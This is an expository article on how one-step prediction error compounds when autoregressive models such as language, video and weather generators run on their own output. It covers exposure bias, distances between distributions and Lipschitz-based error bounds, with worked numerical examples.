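# How prediction error compounds when a generative model is run on its own output

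## What is an autoregressive rollout, and how is its error measured?

An autoregressive model generates a long output one piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability distribution over the next piece from everything produced so far, samples from that distribution, and adds the sample to its input. Language models write text this way, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) after another. Many video generators and several AI weather models now in operational use work the same way.

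Running such a model repeatedly on its own samples is a *rollout*. The number of steps is the *horizon*, written $n$ for a given step and $H$ for the full length. No learned model is exact, so every step introduces some error. Each step's output is the next step's input, so an early error also changes the inputs to later steps. The distance between the generated sequence and a real one after $n$ steps depends on how these errors combine and on how distance is measured.

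Some notation makes this precise. Let $P$ be the true one-step rule: for a current state $x$, $P(x,\cdot)$ is the real distribution of the next state. Let $Q$ be the learned rule. Probabilists call a rule of this kind a *kernel*; "one-step generator" means the same thing here. Both start from the same initial distribution $\mu_0$. After $n$ steps of $P$ the state has distribution, or *law*, $\mu_n$, and after $n$ steps of $Q$ it has law $\nu_n$:

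$$\mu_{n+1}(A)=\int P(x,A)\,\mu_n(dx),\qquad \nu_{n+1}(A)=\int Q(x,A)\,\nu_n(dx),\qquad \nu_0=\mu_0 .$$

### Tokens, video chunks, weather

A language model fits this scheme if the state is all the text so far, because the next token depends on all of that text and not only on the last token. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* for any autoregressive model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the longest input the model accepts). A state is any token sequence that fits in the window. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, few enough that they could extract the full transition matrix of a small GPT-like model. For GPT-3, they estimate that the matrix has about $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries.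 Its training text had roughly $5\times10^{11}$ tokens, so almost every history such a model could meet was absent from training.

In video, each step of the rollout usually produces more than one frame. *Sparse Forcing* (2026), a typical system for real-time video, predicts a chunk of several consecutive frames at a time. It samples each chunk by starting from random noise and gradually removing the noise, conditioned on the earlier frames. In *Clean Forcing* (2026), a related system, each finished chunk is then added to the stored history. The rollout is the outer loop over chunks, and all the denoising passes in the inner loop that produces one chunk count as a single application of $Q$.

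Weather models are the closest example of a textbook autoregressive rollout. WeatherNext 3, Google's global weather model, forecasts the atmosphere up to fifteen days ahead in sixty steps, each covering a six-hour window. Each window depends on the two before it, so the state is a pair of windows (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) factorises the trajectory in the same way. WeatherNext 3 feeds only some of its output fields back in. The rest are "target-only", so an error in one of them does not carry over to later steps.

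The horizon is measured in steps, not hours. *Tyche* (2026) describes GenCast, another weather model, as typically moving in 12-hour steps, so it covers the same fifteen days in thirty steps. A 45-year climate run in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) takes about 16,500 steps.

$P$ is easier to define for weather than for text. The laws of physics determine a next state for any atmosphere, even an unusual one. For text, $P(x,\cdot)$ is the distribution of what people write after $x$, so it is unclear what $P(x,\cdot)$ should be when $x$ is a garbled passage that nobody would write.

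### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

The usual way to train $Q$ uses recorded sequences and one step at a time. For a sequence $w_1,\dots,w_T$ the training loss is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Q(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

and every $w$ in it is real. The model predicts the fifth word from the four real words before it, then the sixth from the five real words before it, whatever it would have written itself. This is *teacher forcing*, a method that *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It can look like a shortcut, but Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that it follows directly from maximum likelihood. By the chain rule, the log probability of a whole sequence is the sum of one-step log probabilities, each conditioned on that sequence's own earlier tokens. Anyone who wants to maximise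 the likelihood of real data ends up with real histories in the formula.

At generation time, a model has no real history to condition on, only its own earlier samples. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described how an early mistake, fed back as input, may put the model in a part of the state space that training never covered, and how the mistakes then amplify. Later that year, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the mismatch *exposure bias* and attributed it to a model having seen only the training data distribution and never its own predictions. Both papers studied tasks such as image captioning, but the definition is not specific to language. The video papers above use the term for the mismatch between clean training histories and imperfect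 generated ones. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural-Operator Surrogates* (Etienam, Blom and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a learned simulator of an oil reservoir that must run for twenty steps on its own predicted pressures and saturations.

Exposure bias and compounding are different, though people often confuse them. Even if $Q$ were equally accurate on every possible history, real or generated, its errors would still carry forward, because a slightly wrong state at step 3 leads to a slightly wrong state at step 4 even under the exact rule $P$. Exposure bias occurs when $Q$ is less accurate on the histories it generates than on real ones, so each step also adds a larger error than the training loss would suggest. Comparing two averages shows this difference in accuracy. The *teacher-forced error* is the one-step error averaged over real histories, and the *own-output error* is the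 same error averaged over histories the model generates.

Schmidt doubts that the training procedure is to blame for errors on generated histories. With enough capacity, a model trained by teacher forcing can match the training distribution, so Schmidt attributes these errors to a failure to generalise to inputs outside the training set. Schmidt also complained in 2019 that nobody had separated exposure bias from ordinary test likelihood. Under either explanation, $Q$ needs to be accurate on histories that differ from the training data, and the teacher-forced loss does not measure this.

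### A path, a step, a whole sequence

Someone judging how good a rollout was can compare three different things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

Comparing one generated path with what actually happened is a poor test of a generator. Suppose a system adds or subtracts 1 at each step with equal probability, and a model has learned this rule perfectly. Its sample for the next step matches the real outcome half the time and misses by 2 the other half, so its mean squared error is 2. A second model that always predicts "no change", which never happens, misses by 1 every time, so its mean squared error is 1. The second model scores better even though its rule is wrong. For the same reason, weather models trained to predict a single next state tend towards smooth forecasts. In the ArchesWeather work, a separate generative model turns the smooth forecast back into a realistic atmosphere.

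Forecasters avoid this problem by scoring many samples against the one outcome, usually with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast with independent samples $X$ and $X'$ and an outcome $y$, the CRPS is the average of $|X-y|$ minus half the average of $|X-X'|$, and lower is better. In the plus-or-minus-1 system, the perfect model has an average miss of 1 and an average spread between samples of 1, so it scores 0.5. The "no change" model also misses by 1 on average but has no spread, so it scores 1. The subtracted term keeps the score from penalizing a model for representing real uncertainty.

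A CRPS computed at a single step tests the *marginal law*, the distribution of the state at that step alone. It compares $\mu_n$ with $\nu_n$, and $\delta_n$ will denote the Wasserstein distance (defined below) between them. The *sequence law* is the distribution of the entire path, so it also describes how the steps relate to one another.

The marginal error $\delta_n$ can be zero at every step even when the model's distribution over whole sequences is badly wrong. Suppose the first day is wet or dry with probability one half each, and the weather then never changes, but the model tosses a fresh fair coin every day. The chance of rain on any given day is one half in both cases, so $\delta_n=0$ for every $n$. But the real chance of at least one wet day in ten is one half, while the model's is 1023 in 1024. Ten days of identical weather are certain in reality and have a probability of about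 0.2% under the model. The one-step rule is also badly wrong, because the model gives a wet day a one-half chance of being followed by another when the true chance is one. A perfect marginal at every step is therefore no evidence that the steps themselves are right.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PathFM* that cumulative demand, peak load, and the time at which a quantity first crosses a threshold all depend on the whole path. Many leading forecasting models output only quantiles at each future time, and no score computed from these marginals can distinguish two distributions over sequences that share them. PathFM instead generates whole paths, and Yao and colleagues built a benchmark of 94 tasks to score them. On an established marginal benchmark, the quantile model TimesFM-3 leads their larger model, 0.4900 to 0.4735. On the path benchmark, their model leads, but only by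 0.5458 to 0.5446. For the path benchmark, Yao and colleagues gave each quantile model the best of several methods for combining its marginals into paths. On ordinary forecasting data, a sensible guess about the dependence between steps seems to recover much of what the marginals leave out.

*Latent Block-Diffusion Temporal Point Processes* (2026), on generating sequences of events, measures the distance between two sequences as the sum of the distances between corresponding events, and builds a Wasserstein distance between sequence laws from this. Any way of pairing up whole paths also pairs up the states at each step, so the sum of all the $\delta_n$ cannot exceed the distance between the sequence laws. A small sequence error therefore guarantees small marginal errors, but the rain example shows that the converse fails.

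"Marginal" can also mean the frequency of each action, pooled along a generated trajectory. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) examines this quantity in language models that continue a sequence governed by a transition rule. The frequencies can drift from those in the prompt even when the model follows the rule correctly at each step, because they also depend on which states the trajectory happens to visit. This drift occurs over time within one trajectory, whereas the law $\nu_n$ describes many trajectories at a single time, so one can change without the other.

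Training objectives mix the levels too. WeatherNext 3 is meant to model the distribution of the whole weather trajectory, but its loss is a CRPS computed separately for each variable, location and time step, so it doesn't score the dependence between one six-hour window and the next. That dependence has to come from the rollout, where each sampled window conditions the following ones.

### Three distances between distributions

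Measuring the error requires a distance between $\mu_n$ and $\nu_n$, or between $P(x,\cdot)$ and $Q(x,\cdot)$. Three distances are in common use, and *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives their definitions and the inequalities between them.

*Total variation* is the largest difference in probability that the two laws give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_A|\mu(A)-\nu(A)| .$$

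The total variation distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ lies between 0 and 1. It equals the smallest possible probability that $X\neq Y$ when one draws $X$ from $\mu$ and $Y$ from $\nu$ and may correlate the two draws in any way.

The *KL divergence* is the average log ratio of the two densities, with the average taken under the first law:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\int \mu(x)\log\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}\,dx .$$

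The KL divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite if any event has positive probability under $\mu$ but zero probability under $\nu$. It matters because, with enough data, minimising the log loss above amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the real distribution to the model's.

The *Wasserstein-1 distance* needs one more ingredient, a *ground distance* $d(x,y)$ between individual states. It also needs the notion of a *coupling*, which is a joint distribution of a pair $(X,Y)$ such that $X$ by itself has law $\mu$ and $Y$ by itself has law $\nu$. One can think of a coupling as a plan for moving a pile of sand shaped like $\mu$ into the shape of $\nu$, and the distance is the average haul under the best plan:

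$$W(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(X,Y)\,].$$

The average distance depends heavily on the plan used to pair the draws. Let $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $Y$ be $+1.1$ or $-1.1$ with equal probability. If the two draws are independent, their signs disagree half the time and the average distance is 1.1. If their signs always match, the average distance is 0.1, the smallest any plan can give.

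How can one be sure of that last claim without checking every plan? The same distance has a second formula, the *dual form*, which Gibbs and Su credit to Kantorovich and Rubinstein:

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu f-\mathbb{E}_\nu f\,\Big| .$$

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them: $|f(x)-f(y)|\le d(x,y)$. For any such $f$ and any coupling of $X$ and $Y$, the averages of $f(X)$ and $f(Y)$ differ by at most the average of $d(X,Y)$. Each $f$ therefore gives a lower bound on the average distance under every coupling, and by the theorem, the largest of these bounds equals the smallest average distance. In the example, $f(x)=|x|$ averages 1 under the first law and 1.1 under the second, so the average distance is at least 0.1. The sign-matching coupling achieves 0.1, so it is optimal.

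The dual form is the main reason to care about a bound in Wasserstein distance. If $\delta_n$ is small, the model gives nearly the right average for every quantity that varies smoothly with the state, including quantities nobody considered when training it. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) note in *Wasserstein GAN* that this guarantee scales. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, its average is off by at most $L\,\delta_n$. For example, if the ground distance is in degrees and $\delta_n=0.3$, the model's mean temperature at step $n$ is within 0.3 degrees of the true mean.

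It does not cover yes-or-no questions in the same way. Suppose the true temperature is certain to be 29.99 degrees and the model is certain of 30.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.02, but the probability of reaching 30 is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The indicator of an event jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. What survives is a version with a margin. Replace the jump by a ramp that climbs from 0 at $a-h$ to 1 at $a$, which has slope $1/h$, and the dual form gives

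$$\nu(x\ge a)\ \le\ \mu(x\ge a-h)+\frac{W(\mu,\nu)}{h}.$$

With $W=0.02$ and a margin of half a degree, the model's probability of reaching 30 degrees exceeds the true probability of reaching 29.5 by at most 0.04.

### What each distance makes of a near miss

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares the three distances on a system like the one above. The true environment adds or subtracts $c_1$ at random, and the learned model adds or subtracts $c_2$. The KL divergence is infinite unless the two constants are equal. Total variation is 1 whenever the two resulting distributions do not overlap, no matter how far apart they are. The Wasserstein distance is $|c_1-c_2|$, which is what most people would mean by the size of the model's mistake.

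The overlap condition matters here because Asadi and colleagues start from a uniform distribution of states. If that distribution is wide compared with $|c_1-c_2|$, the shifted distributions still mostly overlap. With $c_1=1$, $c_2=1.1$ and starting states uniform over an interval of length 1, total variation is only 0.1, but it is 1 when the start is a single known state. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

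For deterministic systems, a single known state is the normal case. Take the rule $x\mapsto 2x$ and a learned copy $x\mapsto 2x+0.001$. From any given $x$, each returns one point with certainty, and the two points differ, so the two distributions don't overlap. Total variation is therefore at its maximum and KL is infinite, even though most engineers would consider the model very good. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) makes the same point for any pair of distinct point masses. This can also happen when the outputs are random. Arjovsky and colleagues consider points spread uniformly along a vertical line and a model that puts the line a distance $|\theta|$ to the side. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, but total variation is 1 and KL is infinite for every $\theta\neq0$, so neither improves as the model's line approaches the true one.

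The standard fix for the infinite KL divergence is to add noise to the output, but the result then depends on how much noise is added. If both versions of the doubling rule get Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence between them is $0.001^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This is 0.005 for $\sigma=0.01$ and 50 for $\sigma=0.0001$, although the rules differ by the same amount in both cases. Arjovsky and colleagues mention an image generator whose likelihood was highest with noise of around 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which was enough to blur the pictures.

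Wasserstein is not always the least strict of the three measures. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives two examples with opposite results, shown in the last two rows of this table. KL is measured from the true distribution to the model's.

| True law | Model's law | KL | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm1$, equal odds | $\pm1.1$, equal odds | infinite | 1 | 0.1 |
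| the same steps, start spread over $[0,1]$ | the same steps, start spread over $[0,1]$ | infinite | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| always 0 | 0 with probability 0.99, otherwise 100 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 1 |
| uniform on $[0,1]$ | density $1+\sin(20\pi x)$ on $[0,1]$ | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.016 |

In the third row, the model is right 99 times in 100 and very far off once. Total variation and KL depend on how often the model is wrong, and Wasserstein distance also depends on how far off it is. In the fourth row, the model's density has fine ripples that the true density lacks. Smoothing them out only requires moving probability a short way, so the Wasserstein distance is small.

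Gibbs and Su relate the three measures by showing that $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}$ and that $W\le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ on a space where no two states are further apart than $D$. A model with a KL divergence of 0.02 therefore has a total variation of at most 0.1 and a Wasserstein distance of at most $0.1D$. So a small log loss gap limits the other two on a bounded space. A small Wasserstein distance does not, in general, limit either of the others. If distinct states are always at least $d_{\min}$ apart, however, it does limit total variation, because $d_{\min}\cdot\mathrm{TV}\le W$.

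### The ground distance

Asadi and colleagues also tested whether the choice of distance matters in practice. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program uses a learned model to predict the *value* of a state, which is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted. They generated 100,000 random reward processes, each with ten states and a discount factor of 0.95, and paired each with a random model. For each pair, they computed the model's error in KL, total variation and Wasserstein distance, and the error in the predicted values. They considered a distance good if it correlated strongly with the value error.

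When each state's reward was its index, so that neighbouring states had nearly the same reward, Wasserstein error tracked value error best. When the rewards were random numbers between 0 and 10, Wasserstein error had no advantage.

The dual form explains why. With index rewards, the reward changes by exactly 1 between neighbours, so it is a 1-Lipschitz function and the guarantee applies at full strength. With random rewards, it may jump by up to 10 from one state to the next, and the guarantee can be up to ten times weaker. The distance between two states then tells us little about how much confusing them changes the reward. The test was small and used random models instead of trained ones, with states on a line, where the inequalities above already keep Wasserstein distance between one and nine times total variation. It still illustrates that Wasserstein distance is informative to the extent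 that its ground distance places states with similar consequences close together.

Whoever measures the error has to choose $d$. An atmospheric state combines temperatures, pressures and winds, and their relative weights in $d$ determine which errors count as large. Tokens have no natural distance. The simplest option is to set $d=1$ between any two different tokens, which makes Wasserstein distance equal to total variation, a standard fact that *Effective uniqueness of the measure of maximal entropy in Ornstein's $\bar{d}$-metric* (2026) uses. That paper also defines a Wasserstein distance between distributions over whole sequences, based on the Hamming distance, which depends on the number of positions where two sequences differ. Under that choice, two texts that differ in one word out of a thousand are close, even if that word, such as "not", reverses the meaning.

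## How does a one-step error grow into an error at step n?

From the second step of a rollout onwards, the model is imperfect and its input is also slightly wrong. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) attribute compounding to the interaction of these two errors. A bound on $\delta_n$ therefore needs one number for the error that a step adds and another for how much a step enlarges the existing error.

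### The added error and the stretch

The first number is the one-step error $\varepsilon$, the largest distance between the true and the learned next-state distribution over all states:

$$W\big(P(x,\cdot),Q(x,\cdot)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x .$$

The second is the Lipschitz constant of a kernel. $K_Q$ is the smallest number for which

$$W\big(Q(x,\cdot),Q(y,\cdot)\big)\le K_Q\,d(x,y)\quad\text{for all }x,y,$$

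and $K_P$ is the same thing for $P$. If $K_Q=0.9$, two copies of the model that start one unit apart have next-state distributions at most 0.9 apart.

Because $\varepsilon$ compares whole distributions, common training errors are poor substitutes for it. *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations* (2026) warns that an error in the mean alone cannot replace it. The "no change" model of the plus-or-minus-1 system has exactly the right mean, but its $\varepsilon$ is 1. Comparing samples with recorded outcomes can instead overstate the error, since even the perfect model of that system, with $\varepsilon=0$, misses by 1 on average. Similarly, the training residual of the weather model *Tyche* is an upper bound on the one-step error, but it can stay positive for a perfect model.

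Even a simple environment can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Asadi and colleagues (2018) describe an agent on a grid that moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. Suppose two copies of the agent are in neighbouring cells of the same row, with an obstacle directly above the right-hand cell, and both choose "up". With probability 0.8 the left copy moves up and the right copy stays, which leaves them two grid moves apart. If both move sideways in the same direction, they remain one apart. The average distance is $0.8\times2+0.2\times1=1.8$, and no other way of pairing the outcomes gives a smaller average. Since the copies started one move apart, the obstacle makes $K_P$ at least 1.8.

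Asadi and colleagues use a cruder constant that is easier to compute. They write the random rule as a random choice among deterministic maps (up, left, right, down) and take the largest Lipschitz constant among these maps, which is 2 here. This constant is never smaller than the kernel's own, so any bound that holds with the kernel's constant also holds with theirs.

### The recursion

Write $\mu Q$ for the law that results from drawing a state from $\mu$ and applying $Q$ once. Then $\mu_n=\mu_{n-1}P$ and $\nu_n=\nu_{n-1}Q$. These two laws differ both in where they start and in which rule they apply. The trick is to insert a third law that shares one of these features with each. Take $\mu_{n-1}Q$, which starts from the real law and applies the learned rule once. The triangle inequality gives

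$$\delta_n=W(\mu_{n-1}P,\nu_{n-1}Q)\;\le\;W(\mu_{n-1}P,\mu_{n-1}Q)+W(\mu_{n-1}Q,\nu_{n-1}Q).$$

The first term on the right is the new error. Both laws start from $\mu_{n-1}$, so draw one state $x$, give it to both rules, and pair the two outcomes by the best plan for that $x$. This is one valid coupling of the two laws, and its average cost is

$$\int W\big(P(x,\cdot),Q(x,\cdot)\big)\,\mu_{n-1}(dx)\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

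The second term is the inherited error. Both laws apply $Q$, but to different starting laws. Pair a real state $X$ with a generated state $Y$ by the best coupling of $\mu_{n-1}$ and $\nu_{n-1}$, so that their average distance is $\delta_{n-1}$. From a given pair $(x,y)$, one application of $Q$ produces two distributions at most $K_Q\,d(x,y)$ apart. Averaging over the pairs gives at most $K_Q\,\delta_{n-1}$. Together,

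$$\delta_n\;\le\;K_Q\,\delta_{n-1}+\varepsilon .$$

The other intermediate law is $\nu_{n-1}P$, the true rule applied to the model's own law. The same two steps then give $\delta_n\le K_P\,\delta_{n-1}+\varepsilon$. The proof in *Tyche* uses this law and replaces $\varepsilon$ with an average over the states the model visits. So the choice of intermediate law starts to matter once $\varepsilon$ is an average instead of a maximum.

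With $\varepsilon$ as a maximum, both inequalities hold at every step, and one may use the smaller constant, $K=\min(K_P,K_Q)$. The two laws agree at the start, so $\delta_0=0$, and repeated substitution gives

$$\delta_1\le\varepsilon,\qquad \delta_2\le\varepsilon(1+K),\qquad \delta_3\le\varepsilon(1+K+K^2),$$

and in general

$$\delta_n\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}K^i .$$

The error made at step $j$ passes through $n-j$ further steps, each of which can stretch it by up to a factor of $K$, so it contributes at most $\varepsilon K^{n-j}$ to the sum. If the rollout also starts from a slightly wrong distribution, as a weather forecast does, the bound gains a term $K^n\delta_0$.

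This is Theorem 1 of Asadi and colleagues, who state it for reinforcement learning, where the next state also depends on an action. If the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every state and under every action, the bound holds for any fixed sequence of actions, with $K$ the smaller of the model's and the true system's constants. They prove it by induction, using the dual form of the Wasserstein distance instead of the couplings used above. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem with the sum starting at $i=1$. That must be a slip, since it would make the error after one step zero.

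*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) had already treated deterministic predictors. With deterministic rules and a known start, $\delta_n$ is the distance between the predicted state and the real one. *Training Strategies for Time Series* (Venkatraman, 2017) gives a proof in a few lines that reaches the same sum. The proof uses only the model's constant, so its bound is looser than Theorem 1's when the model is steeper than the real system, but it requires the one-step error to be small only along the real trajectory. The 2018 theorem extends the result to random systems and adds the choice between the two constants.

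### Three regimes

Everything now depends on whether $K$ is below, equal to or above 1. For $K\neq1$ the sum equals $(K^n-1)/(K-1)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the bound takes these values:

| $K$ | Bound at step 10 | Bound at step 100 | Behaviour as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.100 | levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-K)=0.1$ |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.00 | rises by 0.01 per step |
| 1.01 | 0.105 | 1.70 | rises by about 1% per step in the long run |
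| 1.1 | 0.159 | 1,378 | rises by about 10% per step in the long run |

The values in the four rows differ by less than a factor of three at step 10, but by step 100 the last is nearly 14,000 times the first. A short test is therefore not enough to tell which row a model belongs to.

For $K<1$, Venkatraman's thesis gives the order of the error as $K\varepsilon$. The sum converges to $\varepsilon/(1-K)$, which is ten times the one-step error at $K=0.9$ and a hundred times at $K=0.99$. A contracting system still accumulates error, but old errors shrink fast enough for the total to stay bounded.

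The regimes also differ in which steps contribute most to the bound. At $K=0.9$ and $n=100$, about 65% of the bound comes from the last ten steps. At $K=1.1$, about 61% comes from the first ten, because those errors have the longest time to grow. In an expanding system, accuracy therefore matters far more early in the rollout than late.

How much a better model helps depends on $K$. Suppose the bound has to stay below 1. At $K=1$, one-step errors of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 allow about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. At $K=1.1$, the same errors allow 25, 48 and 72 steps. Each tenfold reduction in one-step error adds only about 24 steps, because $1.1^{24}$ is roughly 10.

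Fitted models are often close to the boundary between growing and shrinking errors. *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* (Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues) fitted a linear model to camera recordings of a slot car, with its position on the track scaled from 0 to 1. The largest eigenvalue of the fitted matrix, which sets the long-run growth of an error per step, was 1.0122. Correcting the model on its own predictions lowered it to 0.9986. At 50 steps, the original and corrected models had almost the same root-mean-square error, 0.0125 and 0.0120. At 300 steps, the original model's error was 0.541, about half the length of the track, while the corrected model's was 0.029. The errors differ so much at 300 steps because $1.0122^{300}$ is about 38 and $0.9986^{300}$ is about 0.66.

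The error grew in the slot car example, but *Tyche* points out that a Lipschitz constant $K$ above 1 only makes growth possible. $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch an error anywhere in the state space, and a rollout may seldom reach states where the stretch is that large. Some systems with $K>1$ even have error bounds that stay finite for all $n$.

### A system that attains the bound

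No better general formula exists in terms of $K$ and $\varepsilon$ alone, because some systems attain the bound exactly. Asadi and colleagues give the example of the true rule $s\mapsto Ks$ and the model $s\mapsto Ks+\varepsilon$. The model is wrong by exactly $\varepsilon$ at every state, and both rules have Lipschitz constant $K$. With $K=1.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a start at $s=1$, the first three steps are:

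| Step | True state | Model's state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.231 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 1.331 | 1.3641 | 0.0331 |

The third gap is $0.01\times(1+1.1+1.21)$, which equals the bound. The gap also equals the bound at every later step, whatever the starting point. If the starting point is random, the model's distribution is the true distribution shifted by the gap. The Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a shifted copy of it is the size of the shift, so this distance equals the bound too.

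After 100 steps the gap is 1,378 and the true state is 13,781, so the relative error is 10%. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether absolute or relative error matters, and the bound covers only absolute error.

The example attains the bound because every error points in the same direction and the true rule never reverses it. If the true rule is instead $s\mapsto-s$ and the model is $s\mapsto-s+0.01$, the Lipschitz constant $K$ is 1 and the one-step error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 at every state, so the bound at step 100 is 1. But the model's second step cancels the error of its first: $-(-s+0.01)+0.01=s$. The gap therefore alternates between 0.01 and 0. Two systems with the same $K$ and $\varepsilon$ can thus have errors that differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

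### Constants that vary from step to step

Some rollouts use a different rule at each step, for instance because the season changes or because the steps have unequal lengths. Let $K_j$ be the Lipschitz constant and $\varepsilon_j$ the one-step error at step $j$. The derivation above never used the fact that they are constant, so $\delta_n\le K_n\delta_{n-1}+\varepsilon_n$, and

$$\delta_n\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\varepsilon_k\prod_{j=k+1}^{n}K_j .$$

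Mathematicians call results of this type discrete Grönwall inequalities. The proof in *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations* makes the products easy to see by replacing exact steps with learned ones, one at a time, starting from the end. For three steps, the sequence of rollouts is PPP, PPQ, PQQ, QQQ, where P is an exact step, Q is a learned step, and the steps are written in the order they act. PPP and PPQ differ only in the last step, so their results differ by at most $\varepsilon_3$. PPQ and PQQ differ in the second step, and the learned third step then stretches that difference to at most $K_3\varepsilon_2$. The last swap gives a difference of at most $K_3K_2\varepsilon_1$. Adding the three terms gives the bound.

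The order of the constants affects the bound. Over four steps with $\varepsilon_j=0.01$, constants of 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 give bounds of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0225, 0.021. Constants of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 give 0.01, 0.015, 0.0325, 0.059. The second final bound is nearly three times the first because the expanding steps come after errors have accumulated. A single constant would have to be 1.5 to cover every step, and it would give a final bound of 0.081 in both cases.

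The step-by-step bound improves on the single-constant bound much more over a long horizon. Suppose that $K_j=0.9$ at 99 steps out of 100, and $K_j=2$ at one step in the middle. The single-constant bound with $K=2$ is about $10^{28}$. The step-by-step bound settles near 0.1, jumps to 0.21 at the steep step and falls back to about 0.14 ten steps later. This improvement depends on knowing which step is steep. If the steep behaviour occurs in a region of the state space that the rollout might enter at any time, every $K_j$ has to allow for it.

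*Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts* (Armegioiu, 2026) uses a recursion of this form for learned simulators of fluids, with a separate growth factor for each step of the true equations. It measures errors in $W_2$, a version of the Wasserstein distance that takes the root mean square of the distance moved instead of the average.

Armegioiu also shows that $\varepsilon_j$ can have a minimum that training cannot reduce. A simulator given only the coarse features of a flow may receive the same input in two situations whose true next-state distributions differ. If those distributions are 0.4 apart, a model without memory must predict the same distribution for both, so its prediction will be at least 0.2 from one of them. At $K=1$, an error of 0.2 at every step would add up to 20 over 100 steps. Adding a memory of earlier states lowers the minimum, because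 those states can distinguish the two situations.

### Limiting the model's Lipschitz constant

Since $K$ is the smaller of the two constants, a developer can lower the bound by making the model less sensitive to its input, whatever the true system does. For a neural network, this means controlling the weights. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so two layers with constants 1.2 and 0.8 give a network with a constant of at most 0.96. Within a layer, the ReLU activation and the addition of a fixed vector both have constant 1, so only the weight matrix affects the product. If the ground distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a matrix's constant is its largest row sum of absolute weights.

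Asadi and colleagues had a reason to want this in reinforcement learning. If the reward has Lipschitz constant $K_R$, the dual form limits the error in its average at step $n$ to $K_R\delta_n$, and summing over all steps with discount factor $\gamma$ limits the error in the predicted value of a state to

$$\frac{\gamma K_R\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)},\qquad\text{if }\gamma K<1 .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $K_R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is 0.47 at $K=0.9$, 0.9 at $K=1$ and 9 at $K=1.1$.

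They tested the idea on two standard control problems, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Pendulum (swinging a pendulum up and holding it there). For Cart Pole, they trained a network on 15,000 recorded transitions to predict the next state, while keeping its weights below a limit $k$. For each $k$, they trained 20 models and kept the one with the median validation error. They then trained a policy entirely inside that model and scored it in the real environment. They did the same for Pendulum with 10,000 transitions. In both problems, an intermediate $k$ gave the best policy.

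A third test used simple curve fitting. The training data were 30 samples from each of five functions, including $x^2$, $\tanh(x)+3$ and $\sin(x)-5$, on the interval from $-2$ to 2. Five networks were trained to learn all five functions from the mixed points. The final Wasserstein error fell and then rose as $k$ increased.

The left side of the U follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the true rule sends two states a distance $d$ apart to distributions $K_P\,d$ apart. A model with $K_Q<K_P$ can separate them by at most $K_Q\,d$, so the one-step errors at the two states have to make up the difference:

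$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(K_P-K_Q)\,d .$$

In the curve-fitting test, $x^2$ increases by 3 between $x=1$ and $x=2$. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 2 can increase by at most 2, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 at one of those points. Luo and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a small constant limits compounding but makes a steep system hard to approximate.

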